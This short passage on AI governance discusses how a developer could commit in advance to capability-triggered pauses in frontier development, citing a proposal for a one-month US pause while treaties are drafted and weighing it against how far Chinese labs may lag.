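A developer can make a pause depend less on its own judgement by deciding in advance what will trigger it. A proposal in Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) would have the United States stop frontier development for one month once AI reached defined levels of capability, and invite other countries to draft treaties. Chinese labs are perhaps six to twelve months behind, so the United States could pause for a month without losing its lead, but probably not for the years that treaties often take. A developer with no competitors could pause until the treaties were signed.
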